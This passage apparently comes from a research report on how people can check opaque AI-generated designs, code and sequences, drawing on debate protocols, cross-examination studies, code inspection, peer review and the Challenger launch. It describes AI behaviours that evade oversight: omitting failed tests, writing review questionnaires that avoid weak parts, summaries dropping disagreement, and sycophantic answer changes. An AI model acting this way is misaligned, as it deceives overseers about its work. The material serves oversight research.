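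Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. These estimates are consistent with the original claim being false, because Bob can hold that exactly one subclaim is false without saying which. Alice will probably choose a true subclaim, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points, so she gains little. If she splits that subclaim in the same way, he will probably be off by about one point at the next level.

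Bob's caution also makes it harder for an honest Alice to succeed, since he can cast a little doubt on everything she says. The protocol therefore guarantees her success only when her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. It rejects true claims that she can support only with unstable arguments. The guarantee against false claims holds on average over many questions. Going from five to ten subclaims per level multiplies Bob's workload by more than 30,000. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error.

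*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) handles the same stable problems more simply, with a guarantee for each question. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim at random to examine. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 do not support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one of these at random. If he draws ten different papers, the chance that he finds none of these is about 4%. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistaken one would overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50.

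This matters a great deal for opaque artifacts, because "nothing is wrong with this design" is about as sensitive as a claim can be. If it breaks down into 1,000 subclaims, one false subclaim makes the whole claim false, but a random draw has only one chance in 1,000 of finding it, as with spot checks. The October paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if the debaters can use human judgment only as a black box, which they can question without knowing anything about how it works. A critic can get around this limit if it already knows where the fault is or has some insight that narrows the search. The judge then needs only one check, but the guarantee is only as good as the critic's ability to find faults.

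### Doing without the second AI

Debate needs two AIs of similar ability with a real incentive to oppose each other, and one of them has to tell the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider these requirements unrealistic and ask what a single prover can establish when the computation relies on human judgment or on an outside source such as the web. Earlier work had shown that no such proof can efficiently cover every computation of this kind, because if the result depends on every outside answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

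They therefore look at computations whose result would stay the same if a small fraction of those answers were wrong. In one of their protocols, the AI first records every question it asked and the answer it used, and commits to the record cryptographically so that it cannot change the entries later. It then gives a short cryptographic proof that these answers lead to the claimed result. The judge picks random entries and checks whether a person would give the recorded answers.

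If a result stays correct when up to 10% of the answers are wrong, it can be false only if more than 10% are wrong, and 29 random checks will then find a wrong answer at least 95% of the time. This version is secure only against a prover that cannot break the cryptography. Another version is secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it requires more communication.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistaken answer could reverse is not very meaningful. They suggest creating it through redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority view. This protects against careless individual answers, but it doesn't make the underlying claim less sensitive. A design can still fail because of one component that nobody examined, even if a hundred reviewers agree on all the others.

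Chen and colleagues also give a protocol in which the judge consults the outside source only once. It requires a source that can be represented as a low-degree polynomial, a fairly simple algebraic formula. Any database can be converted into this form, but it is hard to see how a person could answer questions that way.

### Facts that an AI has learned

All of these results treat the AI's advantage as mainly computational. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) argues that the advantage more likely comes from having learned facts about the world that people have not. It suggests that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, probably succeeds because it has learned regularities in the proteins that nature produces, even though it can appear to solve a computational problem that is intractable in general.

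In one model of debate, the debaters do not know in advance what the judge will accept and must learn it from one verdict after another. For some problems, debaters that compete never learn the right answers, while debaters that cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. For any number *d* greater than 1, there are problems that the best learner can master with *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but if the judge is wrong *k* times, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to *d* × *k*. In more standard learning problems, *k* wrong labels lead to only somewhat more than *k* mistakes.

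These theorems are about training AIs through debate, so they don't directly show how well debate works for judging one finished artifact. Their premise applies more widely, though. If an AI predicts that a molecule is toxic because it resembles thousands of others in its training data, it may have no chain of small steps to show the judge. Debate helps the judge check reasoning much more than it helps check patterns learned from data. Lechner and colleagues' argument seems strongest for biology and weakest for software, where much of what matters follows from the code itself.

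### Which claims about an artifact qualify

These guarantees apply only if someone states a claim and then does not change it. The bound that Zhang and colleagues prove covers one review of one fixed claim, and a revised answer starts a new review. If an AI keeps submitting false versions, each with an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted within 14 attempts is about 51%. The guarantees also don't cover effects that nobody has thought to make a claim about, and hidden effects are often of this kind.

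The claim must also break down into small steps that someone can check, and people must judge those steps correctly. Most debate theorems treat human judgment as correct by definition, so they guarantee the verdict that people would reach if they had the patience to check everything. If people share a mistaken belief, such as that leaded petrol is safe, even a perfect debate can end in the wrong verdict. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed judges who are wrong on some questions as an open problem. Experiments have since measured how accurate judges are in debates, with mixed results.

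Programs come closest to meeting these conditions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate over a large code change, in which the reviewing AI claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding AI traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one library call, the coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that a different version is installed. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

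Zhang and colleagues' framework excludes claims about how a program behaves on every possible input. A formal proof can sometimes settle such claims. There is no agreed test for whether a program is pleasant to use or good for society.

For a device, the conditions hold for claims about the design on paper, such as that every listed part is rated for the voltage it will carry, or that a stress calculation follows from the stated loads. The judge can check the entries one at a time, and a critic can point to a bad one. Checking the calculation cannot show whether the stated loads match the loads owners will put on the machine.

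Questioning can guarantee the least about biological sequences. A judge can confirm that a sequence has the stated length, or that it differs from a published one at exactly three positions. But people usually care about what the molecule will do in a cell, and no known series of small, checkable steps can reliably predict that from the sequence. The AI may cite experiments on similar molecules, and the judge can check that the citations are accurate, but deciding whether the molecules are similar enough takes expertise or laboratory work.

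Spot checks do little to show that a danger is absent from a design, piece of code or biological sequence. For example, the claim "nobody can turn this generator into a bomb" covers every modification anyone might ever think of, so there is no complete list to draw random checks from.

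## Studies of cross-examination in courts and investigative interviews

Courts often must judge claims that no spot check can settle, such as whether a witness remembers an event correctly or an expert's method is sound. In adversarial trials, the opposing lawyer questions each witness before the judge or jury decides. John Henry Wigmore, an American legal scholar, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Supreme Court justices have repeated the phrase in several opinions, as Austin (2013) notes in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments*.

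Wigmore is right only if cross-examination exposes lies and mistakes without shaking honest, correct witnesses, and if listeners can tell the difference. Psychologists have tested both requirements in experiments where they know the truth.

### Honest witnesses

Much of this research is about children, and Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne (2012) review it in *Disorder in the courtroom*. In an experiment by Zajac and Hayne (2003), 5- and 6-year-olds went on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked them to describe what they remembered and answer four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of this interview, and an interviewer then used questions modelled on court transcripts to try to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong. For example, the interviewer might tell a child who remembered trying on handcuffs that someone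 had probably just told them to say so.

Of these children, 85% changed at least one answer and 33% changed all four. They were as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Their accuracy afterwards was not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing, even among children whose first answers had all been right. Children aged 9 and 10 did better in a repeat of the experiment. They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they still changed 43% of their right answers.

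Repeating the questions explains only a small part of the drop in children's accuracy under cross-examination. When O'Neill and Zajac asked a comparison group the original questions again, accuracy also fell, but cross-examination lowered it several times as much. In another experiment, a new interviewer asked the children the original questions a week after the cross-examination, and their accuracy returned to its earlier level. They had evidently given in to the cross-examiner rather than forgotten what happened.

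Adults can also give in to cross-examination. *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (Valentine and Maras, 2011) reports an experiment in which 22 students watched a video of a staged theft. Some watched alone, while others discussed it with a partner who, unknown to them, had seen a slightly different version. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined all the students. The barrister had been told which four changes to their testimony would help a fictitious client. Most students (73%) changed at least one of the four points, but none changed all four. Overall accuracy fell by 26%. The sample was small, and because every student was cross-examined, some of the fall may be due to forgetting over the four weeks.

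Two later online experiments, with 181 and 352 adults, suggest that the accuracy of answers depends heavily on how the questions are worded. Leading questions, which suggest the answer the lawyer wants, did not reduce accuracy, and in the second experiment they were associated with higher accuracy. Questions of the form "Is it not right that the lockers were blue?" reduced accuracy, probably because people who remembered the lockers well could not work out whether to say yes or no.

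The first of these experiments also shows that questioning can reduce accuracy even when wrong answers are more likely to change than right ones. Witnesses changed 53% of their wrong answers and only 32% of their right ones, but about 77% of their answers had been right to begin with, so they made more answers wrong than they corrected. If a share *a* of yes-or-no answers is right at first, and pressure changes a share *u* of the right answers and *v* of the wrong ones, accuracy improves only if (1 − *a*) × *v* is greater than *a* × *u*. Pressure therefore has to be more selective when the respondent is more reliable. For a respondent who is right 90% of the time, wrong answers must be more than nine times as likely to change as right ones.

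### Experts whom the jury cannot check

A jury listening to a scientific expert is in much the same position as someone deciding whether to act on an opaque AI-generated artifact. The jurors can't repeat the research, and they may not know what would make it unsound. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal trial judges to keep unreliable science out of court. If some was admitted anyway, the Court expected cross-examination, contrary evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to protect the jury.

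Psychologists who test these safeguards distinguish sensitivity from scepticism. Jurors become more sensitive if they get better at telling good evidence from bad, and more sceptical if they trust all of it less. For example, a judge who reviews 50 sound artifacts and 50 flawed ones might accept 40 of each. Questioning that only makes the judge more sceptical might reduce this to 20 of each. Half of the accepted artifacts would still be flawed, and the judge would have rejected 20 more sound ones. With greater sensitivity, the judge might still accept 40 sound artifacts but only 20 flawed ones, so a third of those accepted would be flawed. An experiment can separate the two effects only if it varies the quality of the evidence as well as the questioning.

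Levett and Kovera tested the effect of opposing experts in 2008, using the written transcript of a child sexual abuse trial. An expert for the defence relied on research that was either sound or had one of two flaws, such as a missing control group. In some versions an opposing expert testified for the prosecution, and in some of those the opponent addressed the research methods directly. Mock jurors gave more guilty verdicts when an opposing expert appeared, regardless of whether the defence expert's research was sound or the opponent had discussed its methods. The jurors had become more sceptical of expert testimony in general. In three other studies, reported in Levett's 2005 dissertation, *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, a traditional opposing expert also made jurors more sceptical without making them more sensitive to the quality of the research.

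Austin describes one exception, a 2009 experiment by Levett and Kovera in which an opposing expert who discussed methods helped jurors notice a missing control group, although the verdicts did not change. *Making Science Clear in Court*, an overview from the Association for Psychological Science, mentions another, in which the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to take jurors through the flaws and explain why they undermined the conclusion.

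Cross-examination of the expert has a similarly uneven record. In an experiment that Austin and Kovera published in 2015, students acting as jurors heard an expert describe an eyewitness identification study that either had or lacked a control group. Some then heard a lawyer question the expert at length about the study's methods, and others heard only an attack on the expert's credentials. Jurors who heard the questions about methods rated the study as more valid when it had a control group, while those who heard the attack on credentials rated it highly either way.

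A missing control group is a fairly easy flaw to understand, however. Informed questioning did not help in an earlier experiment by Kovera and colleagues, which used research that did not properly measure what it claimed to measure. It also failed with 192 mock jurors in a 2019 study by Chorn and Kovera, which Palo Alto University summarises in *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* In that study, the expert had given a student an intelligence test. In one version, she admitted under cross-examination that the result might be invalid, because she had tested only children whom the school already thought might need remedial classes. Even this admission did not help the jurors judge the quality of the test. Chorn and Kovera wrote that it was unclear what else a cross-examination could include.

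Lawyers also have to know which questions to ask. Austin gave 95 attorneys a summary of the same kind of testimony. They rated the test lower when it was unreliable, but the questions they wrote for the expert did not bring out the low reliability. Some wrote questions about the tester's possible bias, although as a group they had not rated the test lower because of it.

Questions can also damage an expert's credibility without revealing anything. In a 1990 experiment by Kassin and colleagues, people read about a trial in which a lawyer began with a question attacking the credibility of a psychological expert. They found the expert less credible even if the expert denied the suggestion or the lawyer withdrew the question. In *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence*, Thompson and Scurich (2019) asked jurors at a county courthouse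 about a forensic dentist. The jurors found him less credible if the cross-examiner had raised the subjectivity of his judgments and his exposure to information that might have biased him. Their reaction may have been reasonable, but by itself it doesn't show that they could tell a biased analysis from a careful one.

The same problem arises with a critic AI. If people reject more flawed artifacts after hearing from the critic, it may have taught them something about the flaws, or it may just have made them nervous. Their decisions on sound artifacts show which of these happened. William_S feared that people would stop listening to an AI that criticised everything. The jury experiments suggest that people might instead keep listening and reject good and bad work alike.

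### Witnesses with something to hide

Most of these experiments involve people who are trying to tell the truth. *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports* (Fogliati and Bussey, 2015) comes closer to the case of a respondent who conceals a fact. The researchers staged an event for 149 children in kindergarten and third grade. They coached some to deny a transgression they had witnessed, coached others to allege one they had not witnessed, and left a third group uncoached. Most of the coached children lied as instructed in a first interview. In a second interview, cross-examination was better than repeating the original questions at getting the truth from those who had lied. But it also led uncoached children to retract true allegations and made the children less accurate about neutral events. Wigmore was therefore partly right, but someone who did not know which children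 had been coached could not simply trust their final answers.

Other researchers have looked for questions that are hard for liars and easy for everyone else. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) separately interviewed the members of pairs who had eaten lunch together in a restaurant or only claimed to have. The interviewer started with questions that liars would expect, then asked about spatial details and the order of events, and asked each person to draw the layout of the restaurant. Liars' answers matched their partners' less well than truth-tellers' did, but only on the questions they had not expected. By comparing those answers, the researchers could classify up to 80% of people correctly, and the drawings were especially useful.

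Interviewers can ask unexpected questions without asking about obscure facts. *Sorting the liars from the truth tellers* describes an interview built from pairs of questions on the same theme. The first question asks about events the way people normally recall them, and the second asks for a different perspective in time or space. Someone who was there can usually work out the answer from memory, but someone with a prepared story may have to invent it.

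Later results are less encouraging. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, some participants planned to install a virus on a network computer and used a cover story, while others planned to install a harmless presentation program. Neither human coders nor software found any difference in plausibility or detail between the two groups' answers. The unexpected questions only produced longer answers. In *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket When You Were Stung* (Liu, Granhag and colleagues, 2010), unexpected questions made lying and truthful children differ in how willing they were to answer. But adults who watched those interviews were no better at spotting the liars than adults who watched children answer expected questions. So even when a method produces a useful clue, the person judging the answers may need to know what to look for.

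A more direct method is to hold back evidence. *Police officers' use of evidence to elicit admissions in a fictitious criminal case* explains why. A guilty suspect who denies involvement without knowing what the investigator has found typically gives an account that conflicts with the evidence. An innocent suspect usually volunteers the relevant facts. If the investigator reveals the evidence at the start, the guilty suspect can fit a story to it, and the investigator can no longer use this difference to tell the two apart.

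Hartwig and colleagues tested the strategic use of evidence in 2006 with 82 police trainees, each of whom interviewed one mock suspect. Some trainees first learned the technique, which includes letting suspects give their own account before disclosing the evidence. Lying suspects contradicted the evidence more often with trained interviewers. Trained interviewers judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for untrained interviewers, which is little better than chance.

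The difference is impressive, but the experiment was fairly small. *Scientific Interrogation* (2025) still cites the 85.4% figure and reports that numerous studies have found benefits in police investigations, job interviews and security screening. The method also avoids the weakness of the jury experiments, because the interviewer doesn't have to assess anyone's expertise, only compare what the suspect says with a fact the interviewer already has. It cannot work if the interviewer has no such fact.

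### Questioning a model instead of a person

Language models can also give up correct answers under pressure. Sometimes a model apologises and replaces a right answer with a wrong one after a user merely asks "Are you sure?" Researchers treat this as a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A changed answer is therefore poor evidence that the first one was wrong, as it was with the children at the police station.

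The damage depends heavily on the models involved. Even the more selective pair in the simulations by Zhang and colleagues lost about a quarter of the right answers. The arithmetic for witnesses applies here too, and the results are worse when a question has more than two possible answers, because a model that drops a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one.

The children recovered their accuracy when a new adult asked the original questions a week later. With a model, a user can open a fresh session at once and ask the same question in neutral words, leaving out the earlier challenge. If the model gives its first answer again, pressure probably caused the change. If it gives the new answer unprompted, the challenge may have exposed a real mistake. The user can also repeat this test many times, whereas a human witness remembers the previous interview.

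Fresh sessions also make it possible to question copies of one model separately, as Vrij and colleagues questioned their pairs, and researchers have automated some cross-examination of this kind. But the comparison with people is loose. The truthful pairs agreed because they remembered the same lunch, whereas a fresh session has no memory of making an artifact. Unless someone supplies the record, it can only examine the artifact again. Two sessions also share the same training, so they may agree because they repeat the same mistake or leave out the same fact. Disagreement doesn't necessarily indicate deception either, since a model's answers can vary from one session to the next. Vrij and colleagues could compare liars with people they knew to be truthful, and anyone using the method on a model would similarly need to know how much its honest answers vary.

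An AI system's lack of a face or voice matters less than it might seem. The two interview methods with the best results, comparing separate accounts and holding back evidence, depend on what people say, not on how they look or sound.

Holding back evidence may be the technique that carries over best to AI, because software can record which tests an AI ran on an artifact and the results. A judge with such a record can ask the AI about its tests before revealing the record. If the AI leaves out a failed test that is still in its context, the judge can ask about that specific omission, as with the laboratory notebook in the harm example. The omission could be accidental, like the blank medical answers in *IatroBench*, so it does not prove that the AI meant to conceal anything, but it gives the judge a reason to examine the failure before accepting the artifact.

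## Studies of design review and code inspection

Engineers who review a colleague's design have an easier task than cross-examiners, whose witnesses usually have something to defend. The designer normally wants the reviewers to find the mistakes and will answer their questions in good faith. The reviewers' record therefore gives a rough idea of how many mistakes careful questioning can find when nobody is hiding anything.

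### Inspections at IBM

IBM began using formal inspections in the 1970s to find errors in programs before anyone ran them. Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), describes a team of about four people. They are the designer, the programmer who will turn the design into code, a tester, and a moderator who preferably comes from an unrelated project. An inspection of a design goes as follows:

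1. Each member studies the design alone, together with a ranking of the errors that recent inspections found and a checklist of clues. One item on the checklist asks whether the program stores values after calculating them.
2. The team meets, and a "reader", usually the programmer, explains in their own words how they will implement the design. They cover every piece of logic and take every branch at least once.
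3. The others ask questions, but only until they recognise an error. The moderator writes it down and the reader carries on. Nobody looks for solutions at this stage.
4. The designer or programmer fixes the errors and the moderator checks the fixes. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

The method cleverly makes the programmer the reader, because designers who explain their own work tend to explain what they meant. When a programmer who has to build from the document explains what they understood, the designer can hear where it differs from the intended design.

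Fagan judged inspections by the share of a product's errors that they found. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a 4,439-statement program found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing found another eight per thousand, and acceptance testing and six months of use found none. The inspections had therefore caught 82% of the known errors. In a systems program, they caught about two-thirds of the errors reported during development. Another sample of inspected code had 38% fewer errors in later testing than code given a less formal "walk-through". IBM warned that such results depend on many factors and do not represent every situation.

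The 82% is a share of the errors that somebody eventually noticed. If another ten errors per thousand statements in the Aetna program had caused no trouble in six months, the true figure would have been 68%. Hidden effects are often slow or rare in this way, so figures like Fagan's probably overstate how well inspection finds the errors that matter most in opaque artifacts. But most of the logic errors that the Aetna inspections found were things missing from the design, so inspectors can notice omissions as well as mistakes.

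Fagan also explained that if inspections usually find half of the errors in a module, and one inspection finds ten, about ten more probably remain. A long list of flaws in an artifact is therefore a reason to look harder at it, even if its maker has since fixed them.

### Questions that a "yes" cannot answer

Parnas and Weiss (1985), in *Active Design Reviews*, complained that most design reviews were incomplete and shallow. Reviewers received a mass of documents a few weeks beforehand, read what they could, and then attended a presentation by the designers. Many of the reviewers were administrators with no training in software. Anyone who felt intimidated or had not understood the design could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing.

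While redeveloping the flight software of the A-7E, a US Navy aircraft, the designers reversed the direction of the questions in design review. They wrote questionnaires that the reviewers had to answer from the design document. One question about each function was "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" A reviewer can't answer that without finding the assumptions and thinking about them. It would have been too easy to say yes if the designers had only asked whether such an assumption existed.

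The method relies on designers writing down their assumptions. For example, one function reported whether the aircraft's software was in a particular mode, and its document listed the assumption that mode changes are instantaneous. If the designers had left this out, a reviewer comparing the function with the list should have asked what the function would report halfway through a change. The lists repeat what the rest of the document implies, which lets reviewers find contradictions. They also let people who cannot program check whether the assumptions are true.

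Parnas and Weiss also matched reviewers to questions. Experts on a device judged whether the assumptions would still hold for a likely replacement. Other programmers checked the logic. Knowing little about the device could help them, presumably because they would not fill gaps in the document from memory. Each reviewer then met the designers in a small group and might have to defend their answers. A few people reviewed the design as a whole in case the questionnaires had left something out.

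Parnas and Weiss reported that their reviews found "many more errors" than conventional ones, but they gave no counts and had no comparison group. Their point about phrasing is still persuasive, because a judge can't tell from a bare "yes" how much checking went into the answer.

However, letting an AI write the questionnaire for its own artifact would be risky. The Navy's designers wanted their reviewers to find errors, but a designer who wanted approval could write demanding questions about the sound parts of the design and none about the rest.

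### Guide words

Questionnaires and checklists work best when somebody already has an idea of what might go wrong. In the 1960s, chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed a more mechanical way of producing questions, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team divides a process into parts, states what each part is supposed to do, and combines that intention with a fixed list of guide words, typically "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". For each combination that makes sense, the team asks what could cause that deviation from the intention, what would follow, and whether existing safeguards are good enough.

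Take a garden watering system in which a pump moves ten litres of rainwater a minute from a barrel to a greenhouse, for ten minutes every morning. A team might produce these entries:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No water flows | The barrel is empty | The pump runs dry and overheats |
| More | Water flows for too long | The timer sticks | The greenhouse floods |
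| Less | Too little water flows | Leaves block the inlet | The plants wilt |
| As well as | Something flows along with the water | Soil has washed into the barrel | The nozzles clog |
| Reverse | Liquid flows back into the barrel | The hose ends in a raised bucket of plant feed, which siphons back when the pump stops | Plant feed contaminates the barrel, from which the owner also fills the dog's bowl |

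Few people would think to ask whether a watering system could harm a dog. The word "reverse" leads the team to that question even if nobody suspected the danger, which partly answers Wentworth's objection that people do not know what to ask. But the team reaches the last entry only if someone knows about siphons and someone knows about the dog's bowl.

Guide words would have helped less with the report's harder examples. Applying "as well as" to the exhaust of a car running on leaded petrol would identify lead, but engineers already knew the lead was there. The open question was what small amounts would do to people over decades. In the fusion generator case, applying "other than" to the purpose of the machine might lead a team to consider a weapon, but applying it to the flow of coolant would not. With a biological sequence, a team could list many deviations without being able to say what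 any of them would do in a cell.

### Scenarios and checklists

In a controlled experiment published in 1995, Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili compared ways of guiding reviewers. Working in 16 teams of three, 48 computer science graduate students looked for faults in requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Some students read without guidance, others used a general checklist, and the rest followed "scenarios", step-by-step procedures for finding one class of fault. Within a scenario team, one student looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and another for ambiguous or missing ones.

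The scenario readers found roughly 35% more faults than the others. They were better at finding the faults their scenarios covered and no worse at finding the rest. Students with a checklist did no better than students with no guidance. Replications have had mixed results, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the checklist's failure is a warning that a list of sensible questions does little if every reviewer is responsible for all the questions and has no instructions for finding the answers.

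The meetings in this experiment brought no net gain, because teams found some new faults but failed to record about as many that individual members had already found. An article in Communications of the ACM describes several other studies which concluded that meetings are unnecessary, or probably unnecessary, for inspections. A literature survey presented by Bruce Hungerford in 1997 found that meetings delay a project by two weeks on average. These findings cast doubt on Fagan's view that the team finds most errors while listening to the reader. Much of the benefit of an inspection may come from making people prepare.

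### How many planted errors experts miss

Experimenters who plant errors know how many there are to find, which avoids the counting problem in Fagan's figures. The largest such studies involve referees at medical journals, who judge research they have not done and cannot repeat.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial with 607 referees of the BMJ, a general medical journal. The researchers put nine major and five minor errors into three papers that the journal had accepted. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 referees reviewed each paper and found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, so the average referee missed at least two-thirds of them.

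Having several referees helps, but it is hard to predict how much. If each of three referees had an independent one-in-three chance of finding any given error, together they would miss about 30% of the errors. If some errors are hard for everyone to find, the referees will tend to miss the same ones, and the share missed will be higher. Copies of one AI model may also tend to miss the same errors.

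Other studies had similar results. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight errors in a paper, and according to *The Peer Review Process*, no referee found more than five. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes a study with a fictitious manuscript in which 68% of referees did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. Referees also miss errors that were not planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

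Counts of missed errors can make referees look worse than they are. One referee of the paper with eight errors later wrote to Times Higher Education that he had told the journal the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more. He had reached the right verdict after reporting three of the eight errors. This defence works when an artifact has many serious flaws, any of which is enough to reject it, but not when it has only one. The 68% of referees who accepted an unsupported conclusion had missed the most important point.

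In the BMJ trial, trained referees at first found significantly more major errors than untrained ones, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to a summary from the peer-review organisation ASAPbio. Training also made referees more likely to recommend rejection. Because all the test papers contained serious errors, the trial cannot show whether the extra rejections came from better judgment or from the general scepticism that psychologists found in mock jurors.

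A referee usually works alone, runs nothing and cannot interrupt the author, whereas Fagan's teams had the designer in the room and several hours set aside. The two figures also have different denominators, so the gap between Fagan's 82% and the referees' third or less does not mean that engineers are better readers. Someone who reads an AI's design once, unaided, is in a position more like the referee's.

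### The night before the Challenger launch

A review can also go wrong after someone has raised the right concern. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had let hot gas escape through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had told NASA that the seals might not work in the cold.

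The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the discussion from testimony. The forecast temperature at launch time was about 26°F. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and more soot had got past them than on a flight at 75°F. In a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. One of his engineers, Roger Boisjoly, explained that cold rubber is harder and would seal more slowly.

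NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get the data since October. Someone objected that soot had also escaped on the warm flight. One NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation, but he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers decided to recommend the launch.

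Lund later told the Commission that in earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening its staff found themselves trying to prove that the motor would not work, and they could not. Shifting the burden of proof from the maker to the critics makes the same lack of data count in favour of a launch instead of against it. People who question an AI about an opaque artifact will often get the honest answer that nobody knows, so they need to decide beforehand what they will do if that happens.

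A better comparison of the existing records would also have strengthened the engineers' case. The discussion compared one cold flight with soot to one warm flight with soot. The inquiry later also counted the flights without damage. Heat had damaged seals on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones.

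When Thiokol came back on the line with its new recommendation, NASA manager Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly had already lost the argument inside his own company and saw no point in going on. The people listening at NASA had not heard that private discussion and took the silence for agreement.

The objection then failed to reach the people who made the final decision. Late that night Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster project manager, called the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, to say that rough seas might delay the recovery of the boosters. He didn't mention the seals, because he considered the matter resolved at his own level. At five in the morning he and Reinartz told the director of their space centre that Thiokol had been concerned about the weather and that everyone now agreed to launch. The director testified that he would have objected if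 he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers were opposed. The Commission concluded that the people who made the final decision would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. The objection was apparently lost without anyone having to lie, because each summary gave the conclusion and left out the disagreement. An AI's short report on a long piece of work might do the same.

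### Reviewing what AI has written

Many developers now spend their time reviewing code written by a model. In early 2025 the research organisation METR ran a randomised experiment in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with or without AI tools. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date. But the developers misjudged their own speed, which is a reason not to rely on reviewers' impressions of how well they are reviewing.

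*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a case in which an AI wrote 163 lines of code for handling permissions. The code passed its automated checks, and a developer approved it. A more structured review then raised two serious findings. One, which the checks and the developer had missed, was that a list of permitted tools left out five common ones. This is a single example, and the same project devised the review method and graded the findings. But a reader can easily miss an omission like this, because every line that is present looks fine.

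Reviewers of a paper may not read its code at all. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One of them noted that an AI had found an error in a paper's code that would make its core data wrong, and that a human referee would not have opened the code. The scientists did not always read the code closely either. One thought an AI's criticism seemed correct but had not gone through all the code, and another used an AI coding tool to check the point. In such cases, human review is often limited more by time and willingness than by ability.

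The volume of AI-written code makes this worse. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) draws on practitioners' writing about the problem, including an account of a team that uses AI to review 769 AI-written changes a month. It also draws on a report by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, that AI-written code has about 1.7 times as many issues as human code. These sources show where code review is under pressure, but unlike the BMJ trial, they don't measure the share of known flaws that a human reviewer catches.

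Academic reviewers face a similar surge in submissions. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, writes that AI tools now produce, almost on their own, work comparable to papers at major conferences in theoretical computer science. STOC, a leading conference in the field, has adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission must therefore include a video of an author explaining the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. Authors and referees may both use AI. By November 2026 the public list had 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 at the two previous editions.

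The video requirement resembles Fagan's rule that the reader must explain the design in their own words. It gives referees some evidence that a person has understood the paper and can answer for it. However, authors can rehearse an AI-written explanation, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask about a skipped step. Even an author who understands a proof well may have missed a gap in it. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a related proposal from a group of theory faculty, who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and test how well the candidate understands them. Unlike a video, such a test leaves room for follow-up questions.

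## Experiments in which people judge AI answers

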